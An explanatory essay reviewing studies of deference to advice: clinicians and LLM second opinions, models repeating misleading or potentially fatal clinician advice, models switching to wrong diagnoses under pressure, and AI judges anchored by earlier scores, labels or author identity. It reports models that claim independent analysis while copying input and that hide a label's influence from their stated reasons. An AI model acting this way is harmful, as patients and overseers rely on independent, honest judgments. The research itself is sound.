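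A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network. They had shown no overall bias in an initial test, answering "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. In each of 300 further trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network's answer differed from theirs. Their first answers in each trial, given before they saw the network's, also shifted, from 51 percent "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61 percent in the last.

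People who saw other people's answers showed no such drift, partly because human advisors were less biased than the network, answering "more sad" about 55 percent of the time. The label "AI" also mattered, since the share of "more sad" answers rose to about 55 percent both when participants believed the network's answers came from a person and when they believed human answers came from an AI.

Accurate advice also had a lasting effect. In another task, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the measured effects were equally large.

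Glickman and Sharot did not train another network on the advised people's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing. Hiding earlier choices works against a cascade because people still have their private signals. But in this experiment, advice on earlier trials changed the judgments people made on later ones before seeing the model's answer, a problem that cascade theory leaves out. A company could ask moderators for their own labels before showing them the model's, but the model's earlier advice might already have influenced those labels.

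## Clinical studies of AI second opinions

A doctor asking an AI system for a second opinion can give it only the case or also include her own opinion. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with 70 US clinicians, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For 27 of them, the AI system, a version of GPT-4 with a long custom prompt, analyzed each case before they gave their own answers. The other 43 first wrote down their diagnoses and next steps, then pasted them into the system along with the case.

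Physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group each came from. Clinicians averaged 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second, compared with 75 percent without AI. The trial was designed to detect a 10-percentage-point difference between the two orders, so it provides little evidence about a 3-point gap. The 75 percent comes from the AI-second group's first answers rather than a separate control group, so some of that group's improvement could come from looking at the case twice. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, which was not significantly different from either group.

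The prompt told the model to finish its own analysis before considering the clinician's. The person running the sessions noticed that it didn't seem to, and the researchers later checked 58 encounters from two of the cases, half with the AI going first and half with it going second. When the AI went second, its supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time. When it went first, without seeing any clinician's answer, its list included all three of a matched clinician's diagnoses only 3 percent of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent.

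This was a small post hoc analysis of one GPT-4-based system, but a difference of 14 out of 29 encounters versus 1 out of 29 is unlikely to be due to chance. The analysis shows that a clinician could easily mistake her own ideas for independent confirmation, though it doesn't show whether the copied diagnoses were wrong.

### Good and bad notes on the same cases

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured what such notes do to a model's accuracy. They used 61 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models, where a configuration is a model with a particular setting for how long it reasons. Each configuration analyzed each case 20 times under three conditions:

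- It saw only the case.
- It also saw expert notes, with a list of possible diagnoses that included the correct one and a set of sensible next steps.
- It saw misleading notes instead. These had the same list without the correct diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

The prompt again told the models to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. Expert notes raised the share of runs in which the model's list included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The gain ranged from 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 44.2 for a Qwen3 model that doesn't reason before answering. Misleading notes lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points. The share didn't fall for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting, but it fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

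The gain from expert notes is hard to interpret because the notes contained the answer. A model that copied the expert's list without reading the case would get a perfect score. But a model that had missed a rare disease might also recognize it after seeing it in the notes, and confirm that it fits the symptoms. That would be an improvement in reasoning, but it can't be distinguished from copying by the score alone.

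There are signs that the models both copied the expert's list and recognized the correct disease. Before the models saw the expert notes, 65.8 percent of runs included at least three of the expert's diagnoses, and afterwards 93.5 percent did, so the models were picking up the expert's wrong candidates as well as the right one. However, the correct diagnosis also reached first place more often in all 21 configurations. Copying alone wouldn't move it above the others unless the order of the expert's list revealed it. Shuffling the list and telling the model that a computer had drawn it at random from a medical index could help separate the two effects. A model that still improved would be either recognizing the disease or copying names regardless of their source. Adding random diseases to the list would show which.

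The harm from misleading notes may look small partly because the notes only left out the correct diagnosis. They contained no arguments against it, and a model could still add it.

### When reading the notes pays

Whether a model should read a clinician's notes depends on how often the notes contain the correct diagnosis. With the average effects above, the expected gain and loss are equal when about 21 percent of notes do (5.4 ÷ 25.8). So on difficult cases like these, even a fairly unreliable clinician's notes would help the average model.

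The result is different for cases that the model can already solve. Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the 92 sets of notes that clinicians had written in the earlier trial. In 25 of them, the clinician had missed both the correct diagnosis and the next steps needed to reach it. Across all 92, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis in 98.5 percent of runs on its own and in 89.3 percent after reading the notes. Nearly three-quarters of the notes were good, but they could barely improve on GPT-4o's accuracy, while the bad ones could lower it a lot.

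Most of the decline in GPT-4o's accuracy came from one case, where the clinicians most needed a second opinion because nine of the 14 had missed the diagnosis. GPT-4o found the diagnosis 90 percent of the time alone, 98 percent of the time after reading notes from one of the five clinicians who had found it, and 2.2 percent of the time after reading notes from one of the nine who had missed it. Across all 14 sets of notes, its success rate fell to 36 percent.

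Rational herding doesn't easily explain this. GPT-4o was far more accurate than the clinicians on that case, although it had no information showing this. More importantly, the prompt asked for three to seven diagnoses, so the model could include the clinician's diagnoses as well as its own. A clinician's failure to mention a disease is weak evidence against it and rarely a good reason to drop it from such a list.

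### Repeating harmful advice

The misleading notes also recommended next steps, 246 of which clinicians rated as potentially harmful, including 27 that could lead to death. The table shows the average share of these potentially harmful steps that a configuration repeated.

| Possible harm | Repeated at least once in 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58% | 22% |
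| Moderate | 55% | 23% |
| Severe | 41% | 10% |
| Death | 32% | 5% |

Models were less likely to repeat the most dangerous advice, but some repeated it often. GPT-4o repeated 21 of the 27 potentially fatal steps at least once.

The middle column overstates copying, because a model might have suggested some of these steps anyway. Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting produced 31 percent of the severe steps at least once, but including them in the notes raised its average overlap with the harmful advice by no more than about half a point. For GPT-4o the increase was 34 points, so most of its repetition probably came from the notes.

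Lopez and colleagues suggest running a model many times and keeping only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the runs. This would remove everything counted in the middle column but not the last, a reduction of 58 to 84 percent depending on severity. It would also remove some useful advice. When they applied the same filter to helpful steps from the expert notes, it kept 73 percent and discarded about 21 percent. The models had never repeated the rest.

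The reduction looks larger than a hospital would see in practice, because a doctor normally reads one answer, not everything that appeared in any of 20. A majority vote can remove occasional errors but not consistent ones. A harmful step that the model repeats in 30 percent of runs would appear in 30 percent of single answers, and the vote removes it. If the model repeats the step in 80 percent of runs, every doctor sees it after the vote. GPT-4o still repeated eight of the potentially fatal steps in more than half of its runs.

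### Longer reasoning and admitted doubt

More reasoning made some models less vulnerable to misleading notes. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Qwen3 lost 11.7 points without reasoning and 3.9 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear pattern, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing at either setting.

A simpler remedy was to tell the model that the clinician might be wrong. Lopez and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, either by adding a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the notes or by describing the user as inexperienced in the system prompt. With misleading notes and no warning, GPT-5 had included the correct diagnosis 65.1 percent of the time, down from 75.5 percent, and each warning closed that gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with misleading notes that expressed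 uncertainty than with no notes (73.0 against 70.5 percent). The warnings also cut the share of mildly and moderately harmful steps that the models repeated at least once from about 53 percent to about 20. They worked less well on the most dangerous advice, and one version increased GPT-5's repetition of potentially fatal steps from 41 to 52 percent.

The expert notes were just as useful when they came with a warning. This is a little surprising, because a model that weighted notes by the clinician's reliability should have discounted good and bad notes alike. Much of the benefit may come from the name of the disease, which the model can check against the case regardless of how reliable it rates the clinician.

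Expressed doubt can also survive when one AI system passes information to another. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers put unconfirmed diagnoses into patient records and had other models summarize the records. The models repeated many of these diagnoses, but almost always as possibilities, and presented at most 0.6 percent as confirmed.

### Telling a good argument from a bad one

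A model that weighed reasons properly would change its diagnosis more readily for a correct argument than for a wrong one. Lopez and colleagues tested this by asking each model to pick a final diagnosis and then having a clinician disagree. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had picked a wrong one, and otherwise for a plausible alternative that the experts in the original case report had found hard to dismiss.

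The table shows how often selected models switched. The last column is the first rate divided by the second, which measures how strongly the model's agreement supports the clinician being right (a ratio of 4 is 2 bits of evidence).

| Model | Switched to the correct diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
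| Qwen3 80B without reasoning | 94% | 75% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 4 |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 12% | 7% | 1.8 |

GPT-4o and Llama accepted almost any argument, correct or not. Reasoning made GPT-5 more selective, but it also made the model reject about three-quarters of the correct arguments. So the setting that protects a model from bad notes can also make it resist valid corrections in a discussion. The ratios may overstate how well the models tell correct arguments from incorrect ones, because the two columns come from different runs. A model is probably less certain when it has picked the wrong diagnosis, and might then change its answer more easily without judging the argument.

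In 20 of the 21 configurations, the model accepted a wrong diagnosis less often when it was less plausible, although GPT-4o still accepted 79 percent of diagnoses that no expert would have considered. A clinician's explanation had less consistent effects. GPT-5 without extended reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis in 46 percent of runs when the clinician explained the alternative and in 17 percent when the clinician only asserted it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 43 percent of runs after an explanation and 74 percent after a bare assertion.

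*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 308 multiple-choice questions based on common clinical situations. When GPT-4o's answer was wrong and a clinician gave the right one with a valid explanation, the model corrected itself 93.5 percent of the time. When its answer was right and the clinician gave a wrong one with an invented explanation, it accepted the wrong answer 31.2 percent of the time. When the clinician gave no explanation, these rates were 19.6 and 1.2 percent.

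That is a ratio of 3, much better than GPT-4o's ratio on the journal cases. The questions were probably easier, and the researchers used every wrong option, including implausible ones. If one of the two is right whenever they disagree, seeing the clinician's answer would make GPT-4o more accurate as long as the clinician was right in more than a quarter of disagreements. Doctors face the same problem when they get advice from AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had been wrong adopted correct AI advice 64 percent of the time, and those who had been right adopted wrong advice 35 percent of the time.

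### Rank, record and source

Rational herding predicts that models should defer more to better clinicians, and Zhu and colleagues found that they generally did. GPT-4o switched to a medical student's answer in 2.0 percent of disagreements and to a specialist's in 12.8 percent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 3.5 and 14.4 percent.

They also gave the models an invented record of nine earlier cases. When the record showed the physician wrong every time and the model right every time, GPT-4o switched in 0.8 percent of disagreements. When it showed the opposite, GPT-4o switched in 18.8 percent. The change is in the right direction but looks much too small. GPT-4o answers 71 percent of these questions correctly on its own. If the physician were right 90 percent of the time and both spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, the physician's answer would be 3.6 times as likely as GPT-4o's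 to be correct when they disagreed, so a rational model that believed the record would usually have switched.

Ignoring the physician's record helped the models' scores, since most of the physician's answers were wrong whatever the record said. The models may also have treated the record as unreliable. Other results are harder to defend. A correct answer from a medical student reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.2 points compared with no advice. That would make sense only if a student's choice were evidence against an answer, though some of the drop could be variation between runs. GPT-4o also switched answers 6.4 percent of the time for a physician from the United States and 4.3 percent for one from Cameroon, although the prompt said nothing about their ability.

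The number of physicians also had a large effect. One physician who disagreed and named a wrong answer overturned 1.4 percent of GPT-4o's correct answers, while three who agreed with each other overturned 22 percent. As with the two moderators' matching labels, the prompt didn't specify whether the three had reached their view separately. Adding a statement that a clinical guideline supported the model's original answer reduced the 22 percent to 0.7 percent, even though the model couldn't check the guideline.

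Physicians' bare assertions had little influence in these tests, but bare assertions can strongly influence models in other prompts. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49 percent of the time when the sentence only asserted it and 21 percent of the time when the sentence gave invented evidence for it. Prompt wording may explain part of the difference from the other study, where the system prompt told the models to base their decisions on the clinical evidence. An assertion credited to an authority made GPT-5.4 71 percentage points more likely to choose the asserted answer, compared with only 4 points for an assertion credited to a patient.

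A doctor reading GPT-5.4's answers would seldom notice this influence. In a subset of 1,153 questions, 87 percent of the answers didn't mention the assertion, and 61 percent of those answers had adopted the wrong option. Linzmayer and Elhadad also had another model look for answers that the assertion had corrupted. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it caught up to 78 percent of them when it could read an open model's full reasoning, but at most 32 percent from the final answers alone.

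### Images and written reports

In radiology, a model can examine the image as well as read what someone has written about the patient. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked models whether chest X-rays were normal or abnormal, then replaced either the image or the clinical text with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis. With the original image and text, GPT-5 was right 83 percent of the time. Swapping the image reduced its accuracy to 82 percent, while swapping the text reduced it to 18 percent.

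GPT-5 had reason to trust the text more than the image, even if the result looks like blind trust. It was right 83 percent of the time with the text alone and 67 percent with the image alone, which correspond to log-odds of 2.3 bits and 1.0 bits. If the errors from the two sources were independent, a rational model that had to give a one-word answer should follow the text whenever they conflicted. It would then be wrong nearly every time in an experiment that always supplied the wrong text. The benchmark may also favor text, since researchers usually extract diagnostic labels of this kind from written reports.

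When GPT-5 had both the image and the text, it stopped working as a check on the text. It was no more accurate than with the text alone, and its answer hardly depended on the image. As in an informational cascade, a doctor who had already read the text would learn almost nothing new from its agreement.

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) tested the effect of a specialist's opinion more directly. It gave five models 200 dental and jaw cases, half with images. Average accuracy fell from 58.8 percent without a suggestion to 35.5 percent when the prompt said that a radiologist favored a specific wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell less when the prompt said only that the finding "is thought to be associated with" the same diagnosis. The models' average confidence fell from 90 to 77 percent after the radiologist's opinion, but they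 were no longer more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

These models may still have deferred too little to a real radiologist. Two specialists who separately diagnosed the 200 cases agreed on 193. They had reviewed the cases while the researchers were developing them, so their agreement probably overstates how accurate a radiologist would be in practice. But if a typical radiologist were even 80 percent accurate, a model that was right 59 percent of the time should usually have adopted the radiologist's diagnosis. No model did so in more than 54 percent of cases. An experiment in which the specialist is always wrong can measure how much a model defers, but researchers need specialists who are wrong as often as real ones to tell whether it defers too much.

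## Tests of AI judges that are shown an earlier label

In the clinical studies, the models advised doctors who made the final decision. Developers also use language models as judges, whose verdicts can take effect without anyone reading them. An AI judge receives a piece of work and instructions, then returns a score, a category or a choice between two answers. For example, Lopez and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read other models' responses and decide whether a clinician's argument had changed the diagnosis.

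Earlier verdicts can easily end up in a judge's prompt. When a system sends rejected work back for revision, the previous score may stay in the record that the judge reads next. One program may also pass its label to the next program along with the item. Developers often assume that each verdict is independent of the ones before it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*.

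### A failing score from an earlier round

They had GPT-5.2 write 20 answers of decent but unexceptional quality, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight other models scored every answer from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. Each judge saw the same answer under three conditions:

- with no information about earlier rounds
- with a note that the answer was a revision
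- with a note that the answer was a revision, an attempt number and a prior score

The prior score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, so it was always a failing score, but the prompt presented it as real. Kapetanovic and colleagues repeated each evaluation 100 times at four randomness settings. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 produced usable scores.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw a prior score. The table compares the third condition with the first.

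| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, since its change in score was indistinguishable from zero. Scores for code review fell by only 0.05 on average, while those for the other three types of work fell by about 0.3.

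The prior score may not have caused the whole drop, because the third condition also added an attempt number and changed the layout of the note. Every prior score was a fail, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would have raised the judges' scores.

### Weighing the score or reacting to it

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 reacts more to a prior score of 1.0 than to one of 3.9, as it should if it weighs the score as evidence. They used one piece of creative writing, chosen because it showed a strong effect. The model gave the piece 5.00 with no note and 4.80 when the note said only that the piece was a revision. When the note included a prior score, the model gave 4.36 on average, and the size of the prior score made almost no difference. If GPT-4.1 had given the prior score a fixed weight, a 1.0 would have lowered its own score more than three times as much as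 a 3.9.

A judge would behave this way if it reacted to any low number, or to being told that the text had failed before. The second seems more likely, because ordinary anchoring depends on the number's value, as it did in the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

GPT-4.1 behaved differently on a summary about relativity, where each extra point in the prior score raised the model's score by 0.27 points, as if it gave the prior score about a quarter of the weight. That weight would lower the average score by 0.47 points, close to the actual drop of 0.43. This result fits both anchoring and sensible weighing, so the evidence against weighing comes mainly from one text. Two larger Llama models that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested in the same way hardly changed their scores in response to the prior score.

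A quarter of the weight is not obviously too much for the random score, because the judges could not have detected that it was random. If another competent judge had given the same text a 2, that score should have been taken into account, and two equally reliable and independent judges would each deserve half the weight. However, the prompt said that the text was a revision, so the old score applied to an earlier version and should have counted for less.

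The influence can harm the developer even if the judge's reasoning is sound. A revision that deserves to pass might fail because the first draft did. Anyone who later averages the two scores would also count the first one twice, as the naive herders did. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore present their result as a failure of independence and don't claim that models knowingly follow random numbers.

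### Rechecking labels on business messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real items from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labeled each item as compliant, "drifting" or prohibited. An older classifier, based on Llama 3 8B, had mislabeled 222 of them.

When GPT-4.1 rechecked those 222 items without seeing the classifier's label, it corrected 21.6 percent. With the wrong label visible, it corrected only 11.3 percent. For the 219 items that the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead. Its accuracy on these fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent, and it switched to the wrong label on 10.2 percent of the items it had judged correctly on its own.

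People supplied the correct answers in this test, but the labels shown to GPT-4.1 came from a classifier or from the researchers. The test is therefore only indirect evidence about how an AI judge would treat a human moderator's label.

The test also illustrates correlated errors. Without seeing the label, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake as the classifier on 66 percent of the 222 items. With the label visible, this rose to 82 percent. Someone who saw only the second figure would greatly overestimate the label's influence.

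GPT-4.1 was also no more accurate than the classifier. The reported percentages imply that it was right on 215 of the 441 items on its own, and the classifier on 219. They disagreed on 128 items, of which GPT-4.1 got 48 right, the classifier got 52 right, and both got 28 wrong. A rational judge that knew this record would have found the classifier's label about as credible as its own reading.

Some wrong labels influenced GPT-4.1 more than others. It disagreed with 76 of the classifier's mistakes when it could not see the classifier's labels, but with only 41 when it could, a drop of nearly half. Showing it the assigned wrong labels reduced its disagreements by only about 8 percent. The classifier's mistakes were probably more plausible, and the items harder, which suggests that GPT-4.1 was still comparing the label with the message. If it had only been anchoring on the label, the difference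 would not have been so large.

Kapetanovic and colleagues never showed GPT-4.1 a correct label, so the test measures only the harm from showing it labels. If the classifier's correct labels had removed disagreements as often as its mistakes did, GPT-4.1 would have gained about 24 correct answers and lost 23. Its overall accuracy would then have barely changed, but a supervisor would have learned less from its agreement with the classifier.

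### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Two changes to the prompt had mixed effects. One told the judge to disregard earlier scores and information about revisions, and the other told it to analyze each criterion separately before deciding. The table shows GPT-4.1's results on the business messages.

| Prompt | Classifier's mistakes corrected, label hidden | Classifier's mistakes corrected, label visible | Accuracy on the other items, no label | Accuracy on the other items, wrong label visible | Correct answers that switched to the wrong label |
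|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.6% | 11.3% | 76.3% | 68.5% | 10.2% |
| Step-by-step | 36.9% | 22.5% | 68.0% | 62.6% | 13.4% |
| Warning | 29.7% | 22.5% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 4.3% |

Here, the warning stopped the assigned wrong labels from reducing accuracy on average, though the classifier's own mistakes still prevented some corrections. Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 disagree with the classifier more often, even when it couldn't see the classifier's answers. This raised accuracy where the classifier was wrong but lowered it where the classifier was right. The reasoning did little to reduce the effect of seeing a label.

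On the relativity summary, showing a prior score lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points with the standard prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning, so neither change helped. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but showing one still lowered GPT-4.1's score. A developer who tested only whether prior scores of 3.9 and 1.0 led to different results would wrongly conclude that the warning had solved the problem.

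Longer reasoning may not protect an AI judge from an earlier opinion, because the model can use that reasoning to justify the opinion. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models with false statements that most people favored the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped sharply on questions about which of two responses people prefer, although reasoning models were less affected than other models on factual questions. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 first evaluated the answers independently, then noted the conflict with the majority and gradually changed its criteria to fit the majority's view.

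Newer judges seem much less sensitive to this kind of pressure. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), majority opinions favoring the worse response changed only 1 to 6 verdicts per 100, beyond chance variation, in five judges from 2026. Authority cues still changed 9 to 32. The judges in the main experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues are older, so their exact figures may not apply to current models. But a judge that ignores majorities could still be swayed by a label that looks official.

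### Scoring a decision or making one

A judge has to see the earlier label when its task is to evaluate that label. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) studied programs that decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 saw two entries and the program's decision, "match" or "non-match", and scored from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supported that decision.

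The judges often did this badly. A correct decision outscored an incorrect one between 12 and 87 percent of the time, depending on the model, data and program, while chance would give 50 percent. An eight-step reasoning procedure didn't fix this. When Ravideshik and Kejriwal hid the decision and asked how likely the entries were to match, the models did far better in most cases. On medical entries, a matching pair outscored a non-matching pair 93 to 95 percent of the time. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, though, because predicting a match is a different and possibly easier task than grading someone else's decision.

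The researchers also reversed only the displayed decision. With the eight-step procedure, this moved the score by more than 2 points in 53 to 99 percent of pairs, and the strongest model's scores moved most. A good judge has to react to the reversal, because if "match" deserves a 9, "non-match" should get a very low score, so these shifts don't necessarily show extreme deference.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal make this point themselves, so they also examined the direction of the shifts. In 12 of 15 combinations of data, program and model, the direction was consistent with a judge that checks each decision against the evidence. The clearest sign that judges were following the label came from pairs with nearly identical names, when the prompt gave little guidance.

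One of their examples shows the opposite of deference. A program correctly decided that the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* was not the same thing as the film series of that name, but the judge gave this decision only 3 out of 10. Given the same pair without the decision, a model wrongly predicted a match with a confidence of 8 out of 10. The low score is consistent with the judge relying on its own mistaken reading rather than the label.

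### Irrelevant numbers and names

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a number that isn't evidence can shift a model's estimate, using 100 estimation questions in two formats. In the first, the model said whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, and then estimated the quantity. In the second, the question followed an unrelated statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114."

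By their criteria, anchoring affected between 22 and 61 percent of the questions, with the lowest rates in the two reasoning models. Some of the shift in answers in the first format could be reasonable, because people who ask whether something is above 2,500 usually have a reason to pick that figure. A number from a slot machine carries no such information, yet it affected 68 percent of the questions in the smallest Llama model, compared with 13 percent in GPT-4o and 5 percent in a large Qwen3 model. Language models can therefore anchor on an uninformative number, but this was fairly rare in the most capable ones tested.

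Huang and colleagues also used ten questions to look for the effect inside Llama 3.1 8B. They disrupted the model's processing, then restored its original activity at one word and one layer at a time to see which parts influenced the answer. The anchor's words mattered mainly in the first half of the model's 32 layers. This suggests that an anchor acts early, before the model combines words into more abstract meanings, and that later reasoning might dilute it. But having the model set its own standard before answering reduced the share of anchored questions from 35 to 25 percent in this model and didn't help overall in Qwen2.5 7B.

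Using this result to explain how AI judges behave would be risky. Llama 3.1 8B showed clear anchoring on Huang and colleagues' questions, yet it was the only judge whose scores didn't reliably fall in the experiment that showed prior scores. A model's resistance to anchoring in one task may be a poor guide to its resistance in another.

An AI judge's verdict can also change when the judge is told who wrote a text but not what anyone thought of it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics, and varied the supposed author. When no author was given, average agreement was above 90 percent. All four models agreed less when the prompt attributed the statement to "a person from China". The effect was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese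 model, whose agreement fell by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international relations.

In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0 percent when it was attributed to a person from China. Its reasoning was that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle. The model had judged whether the author held the expected view instead of how good the argument was. An earlier label could have a similar effect if it led a judge to assess whether the label was defensible instead of whether it was correct.

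A judge's stated reasons may not reveal such an influence. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and a Gemini model compared pairs of texts that had been given invented labels of origin. They favored texts labeled as written by an expert, followed by those labeled as coming from a person, a language model and an unknown source, in that order. They never mentioned the labels in their explanations.

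### Labels and scores that people supplied

Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, tested a situation close to the moderator's. They gave models several labeled examples, then asked which emotions a short text expressed. One of the examples was the same text, with either the label people had given it or a random one. They told the models to identify the emotions, so a model could repeat the label or replace it.

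On one set of texts, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B usually repeated the human labels they were shown and rejected most of the random ones. When shown a random label, they gave answers closer to the unseen human label than to the random one. Smaller models tended to copy both kinds of label. On a second set of texts, even GPT-4o mini accepted random labels more readily.

This is much like the coin-toss test for anchoring, and the larger models partly passed it. But their answers still matched the human labels far more often when the prompt included them than when the models classified texts unaided. The prompt didn't identify who had assigned the labels, so a human label's advantage must have come from how well it fit the text. Chochlakis and colleagues expected this pattern, in which a visible label sways the model's answer if the model already rates it plausible, but not if the model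 rates it very unlikely. A judge of this kind would catch a moderator's absurd mistakes but miss plausible ones.

Only six student researchers compared GPT-4's replacements with the original labels, and they tended to prefer the replacements. Smaller classifiers trained on the corrected labels were barely more accurate.

In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) tested AI judges on 98 health research papers that specialists had rated from 1 to 4. They gave the judge the specialists' score in the prompt, falsely attributed it to another AI model, and told the judge to depart from it only on substantial evidence. This made the judges more accurate in every setting they selected. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, matched the specialists on 84 percent of papers, up from 64 percent.

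Preiss and Yang also showed the judges each paper with each of the four possible scores in turn. The final score matched the supplied one in 32 percent of cases, which they take as evidence that the models didn't simply copy. A judge that ignored the supplied score would match it 25 percent of the time, so the influence was modest on average. It was probably stronger when the supplied score was plausible.

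The written reviews suggest that the judges often adopted a score without finding the specialists' reasons for it. When a judge corrected a score that had been too high, its review covered only 24 percent of the weaknesses the specialists had raised, compared with 20 percent when it kept the high score. An author who received a corrected review would get the right score but mostly different criticisms from the specialists', and an editor might mistake the review for independent support for the score.

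An AI judge can also be shown several human opinions at once. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025) had GPT-4o combine the human reviews of each of 50 papers into one assessment. GPT-4o gave the first review a weight of 0.255, while human committees gave it 0.193. If the order of the reviews is arbitrary, the extra weight looks like anchoring, but the sample is small. Shuffling the reviews would be a more reliable test.

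An AI judge can agree more closely with people without judging better. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models graded 55 physics essays with or without examples that people had already marked. The examples cut the models' average distance from the human marks from 13.4 points to 3.2, less than the typical gap between two human graders. The models had learned the usual range of marks, but they still couldn't tell which essays people had rated higher. The human graders also barely agreed with each other on the ranking.

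For content moderation, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) proposes that models read moderators' written decisions and flag vague reasons or misunderstandings of the content. The paper bases this suggestion on similar tools in peer review and does not test it. A direct test would show an AI judge the same moderation labels, right and wrong in realistic proportions, and vary whether they are attributed to a moderator, a classifier or a coin toss.

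## How an AI overseer should use a human label

Such a test would measure how far an AI judge follows a moderator's label, but not whether the judge should see the label at all. That depends on whether the company wants the most accurate decision on each post or wants to find the moderator's mistakes. An AI overseer may need opposite instructions for these two jobs.

### A thousand labeled posts

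Suppose a moderator labels 1,000 posts, half of which break the rules. She is right about 80 percent of posts of either kind, so 200 of her labels are wrong. The AI's independent answer is right 70 percent of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. Then:

- both are right on 560 posts
- both are wrong on 60
- only the moderator is right on 240
- only the AI is right on 140

If the company shows the AI the label and asks for its single best answer, the AI should always repeat the label, because the moderator is more reliable than the AI. It will be right 80 percent of the time but catch none of the 200 errors.

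If the company hides the moderator's label from the AI, the AI disagrees with the moderator on 380 posts, including 140 of the 200 with wrong labels. The AI's answer shouldn't automatically replace the label, because the moderator is right in the other 240 disagreements. But a reviewer who checked these 380 posts would find 140 errors, compared with only about 76 in 380 posts chosen at random.

Agreement is also stronger evidence when the AI hasn't seen the human's label. Of the 1,000 posts, the human and the AI agree on 620, and 560 of those labels are right, or 90 percent. If the AI instead copies the human's labels, a supervisor who thinks it judged independently will also be 90 percent confident in them, though only 80 percent are right. She will expect about 100 wrong labels among the 1,000 posts, and there will be 200. One warning sign is that the AI never disagrees, since two independent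 judges with these accuracies should disagree on 38 percent of posts.

Asking the AI for a probability instead of a verdict keeps this information even when the AI sees the label. A rational AI reports about a 90 percent chance that the label is right when its own reading agrees with the label, and 63 percent (240 out of 380) when it doesn't. A supervisor can then send those 380 cases for review and find the same 140 errors.

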